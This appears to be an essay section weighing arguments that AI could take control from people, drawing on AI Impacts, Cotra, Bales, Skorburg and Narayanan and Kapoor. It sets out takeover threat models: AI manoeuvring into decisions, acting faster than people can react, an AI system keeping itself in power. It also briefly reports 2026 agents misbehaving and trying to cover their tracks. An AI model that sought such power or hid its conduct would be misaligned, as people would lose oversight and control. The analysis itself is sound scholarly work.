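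AI could also threaten people's control over decisions. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, by the research group AI Impacts, starts from the prediction that AI will become much better than people at making decisions. People will then hand over most decisions where competence matters, and AI systems may be able to manoeuvre themselves into making others. If AI makes most decisions, people no longer control the future. AI Impacts adds that the same could happen if AI were cheaper or faster than people, even if its judgement were no better.

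AI Impacts also gives the objection that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software far better than they are at its task. A navigation app has better information about the roads than any driver, but the driver still chooses where to go. A company's payroll program makes thousands of calculations that no one checks by hand, and its owners don't lose power as a result.

This objection works as long as the owner can judge the result. A driver who asked for the airport and arrived at a beach would notice. Cotra gives an example in which the owner can't judge. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it until he grows up. Many people apply, and he has no trusted adult to advise him. He can interview them and give them trial tasks, but a swindler might do as well as an honest manager, because the child doesn't know enough to tell them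 apart. He would have very little control over the company even though he legally owned it.

Kings who came to the throne as children were in much the same position, and their regents often took advantage of it. But those kings could dismiss their regents once they grew up, whereas people may never catch up with AI systems that keep improving.

Another objection is that machines are still far from taking nearly every role. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, contrasts AI agents with Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo spent more than a decade on its system and first deployed it, with safety drivers, in fenced-off areas of suburban Phoenix with new roads and predictable sunshine. By June 2026 its taxis had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads. By contrast, agents built on language models have been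 released to the public with many capabilities but poor reliability.

Skorburg thinks this gap protects people from a sudden takeover for now, but won't last. Most ways of closing it involve rebuilding human work to suit AI, much as Waymo began on roads that suited its cars, and this worries Skorburg more than an AI rebellion does. An office might switch to standard forms because its AI system handles them well, and stop considering cases that don't fit. The staff would remain but have less to decide.

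Of the four differences, replacement is the easiest to defend as new, because no earlier technology or institution could do without people in general. But it is still largely a prediction, and its effect would depend on how many people AI replaced. If AI replaced 60% of workers and the other 40% ran essential services, those 40% might have more bargaining power than before, while the rest had very little. Power would then shift mostly from some people to others. Only a nearly complete replacement would remove the whole population's leverage at once.

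### Faster than people can react

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares society to a driver who has to stop. A car keeps moving until the driver reacts, so even perfect brakes can't stop it immediately. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking. It argues that people likewise need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, so if AI makes events move fast enough, human choices will have a negligible effect on them.

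AI systems themselves might move faster, and so might the development of new ones, the invention of other technologies such as weapons, and the changes in society that follow. The flash crash involved only the first of these. Faster social change would be much harder to deal with, because a parliament can't pause it while deciding what to do, the way an exchange paused trading for five seconds during the crash.

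The damage a problem does depends on how fast it grows compared with how fast people respond. For example, if a fault starts with one unit of damage that doubles every day, and people take a week to respond, the damage doubles seven times and reaches 128 units. If it doubled every hour instead, it would double 168 times in that week, and the response would come far too late to save anything. A response within seven hours would again limit the damage to 128 units.

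In general, the damage is 2^(*r*/*d*), where *r* is the response time and *d* is the doubling time. If AI made both 24 times shorter, the damage would be the same. AI Impacts raises this as a counterargument, since AI will probably speed up how people detect and respond to risks as well as the risks themselves.

Machines that respond quickly can protect people, but people keep control only if they chose what the machines would do. No one could have stopped the 2010 crash in five seconds, but the exchange's staff had decided long before when trading should pause, and the pause gave human traders a chance to look at prices and start buying. Speed therefore threatens control mainly when people couldn't have written a sensible rule in advance, or when so much changes between committee meetings that the committee's rules are always out of date.

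Nuclear weapons already required decisions almost as fast as people could make them. Petrov had minutes, and a president facing a real attack would have had little longer. Governments coped partly by giving themselves more time to decide. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and each put missiles on submarines that could survive a first strike, so that neither had to fire at the first warning. Similar measures may be possible for AI, though competition would discourage companies from adopting them.

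AI Impacts also lists the objection, close to Garfinkel's view of history, that deliberate steering may not have much to do with whether civilisations survive. If it doesn't, a world that moves too fast to steer might be no more dangerous than the slow world of the past. But even Garfinkel's foragers could see their neighbours planting crops and had years to decide whether to join them, and people who had only days would lose that chance as well.

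### A loss that nobody can reverse

Most earlier losses of control came to an end. Dictators died and their successors often ruled differently, as in the Soviet Union after Stalin died in 1953. Companies went bankrupt or lost lawsuits. Enslaved people revolted, escaped and won allies. None of this was quick or certain, but it meant that the descendants of people who lost control could usually hope to regain some of it.

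Suppose, with invented figures, that people under an oppressive regime have a 1% chance of ending it each year. The regime then has about a 37% chance of surviving a century (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about a 5% chance of surviving three. If the yearly chance of ending it were zero, the regime would last for ever. A person living under it for a few decades might hardly notice the difference, but it matters greatly for the long run of civilisation.

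AI might bring the yearly chance of recovery close to zero because it could remove several causes of recovery at once. AI systems don't grow old, and people could copy them before they failed. Robot soldiers wouldn't change sides. A human dictator who commanded such systems would still die, but could leave instructions that the systems would continue to enforce.

An AI system that wanted to stay in power wouldn't need a human dictator. Human extinction would be the surest way for the loss of control to become permanent, and that claim doesn't depend on a theory about stable regimes. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if developers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods.

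Permanent loss of control isn't entirely new either. A large nuclear war might have ended civilisation at any time since the 1950s, and many peoples have lost languages and homelands for good. But nuclear weapons threatened everyone's control, including that of the governments that owned them, so those governments had a strong reason not to use them. A lasting regime built on AI would benefit some people or AIs, who would want it to continue.

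The case for permanence depends heavily on the other differences. Computers wear out, and at present they need miners, chip factories, power stations and repair crews. As long as people do that work, they can withhold it. Rival AI systems might also fight each other, or drift away from their original goals, and leave openings that nobody could predict. Calling a loss of control permanent is a claim about thousands of years, and the only evidence about institutions over such a period is that all of the old ones have changed. A more reasonable claim is that AI could make a loss of control last much longer than earlier losses did, and that nobody can rule out its lasting for good.

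### When AI gains power, do people lose it?

An AI system could be powerful without disempowering anyone. If an AI ran a railway and changed the timetable whenever passengers voted for a change, it would have great influence over the trains, but the passengers might have more influence than they had under human managers. Bales therefore holds that the claim that empowering AI would disempower humans needs its own empirical support.

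Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment: incapacitation, in which people lose power over their own lives; disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses power over its future; and domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people. Each can be compared with different things in the past.

Domination is old, and slaveholders and secret police practised it without computers. AI could change who dominates and make domination easier by watching everyone at once. Incapacitation is also old, since people have lost livelihoods to factories and homes to reservoirs, but no earlier cause could have incapacitated nearly everyone while production kept growing.

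Disenfranchisement, as Bales defines it, would be new because it concerns humanity as a whole, and until now every ruler, official and shareholder has been human. People who had no say under a human emperor might reasonably ask why they should care. The best answer is that the emperor needed farmers and soldiers, could be frightened by a riot and would one day die. If an AI system had none of these weaknesses, even people who had always been powerless would lose their descendants' best hope of change.

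### AI as normal technology

All four differences assume that greater capability will turn fairly directly into power over society. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Their use of "normal" includes technologies that transformed society, such as electricity and the internet. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

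Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now rate AI's potential more highly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on those capabilities. For example, AI might help discover a new drug in a week, but regulators would still want to see clinical trials, which take years.

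Kapoor and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes. One is technological determinism, in this case the belief that superintelligence will overcome every such bottleneck. They find it among the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to stay safe. The other mistake is to treat existing professions and rules as fixed and make technology fit them. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions, so that drug trials become faster without becoming careless, and to make society resilient enough to withstand the harms that still occur. They consider alignment only one of many defences.

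They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which might make progress much faster, but they question how people measure this automation. Most tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's results on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

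The incidents of 2026 led Kapoor and Narayanan to revise some of their views. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. But they think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change. The agents were still bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm when their misbehaviour became public. The public reacted fiercely, and people still had time to act on the warning.

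The bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that control will vanish overnight, but a weaker reason to doubt a slow loss, because they consist largely of people. A drug trial takes years partly because doctors, patients and officials all have to agree to things, which gives each of them some influence over the result. Competing companies and countries will be tempted to remove such delays, including some that protect people. Kapoor and colleagues would themselves like to remove some of these delays.

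How much control people lose depends largely on which bottlenecks AI removes. A regulator that replaces an animal test with a computer simulation gets medicine to patients sooner without reducing their say in the matter. If it lets an AI system decide which risks are acceptable and dismisses the staff who could have disagreed, approvals may come even faster, but patients will have fewer people to appeal to when the system is wrong.
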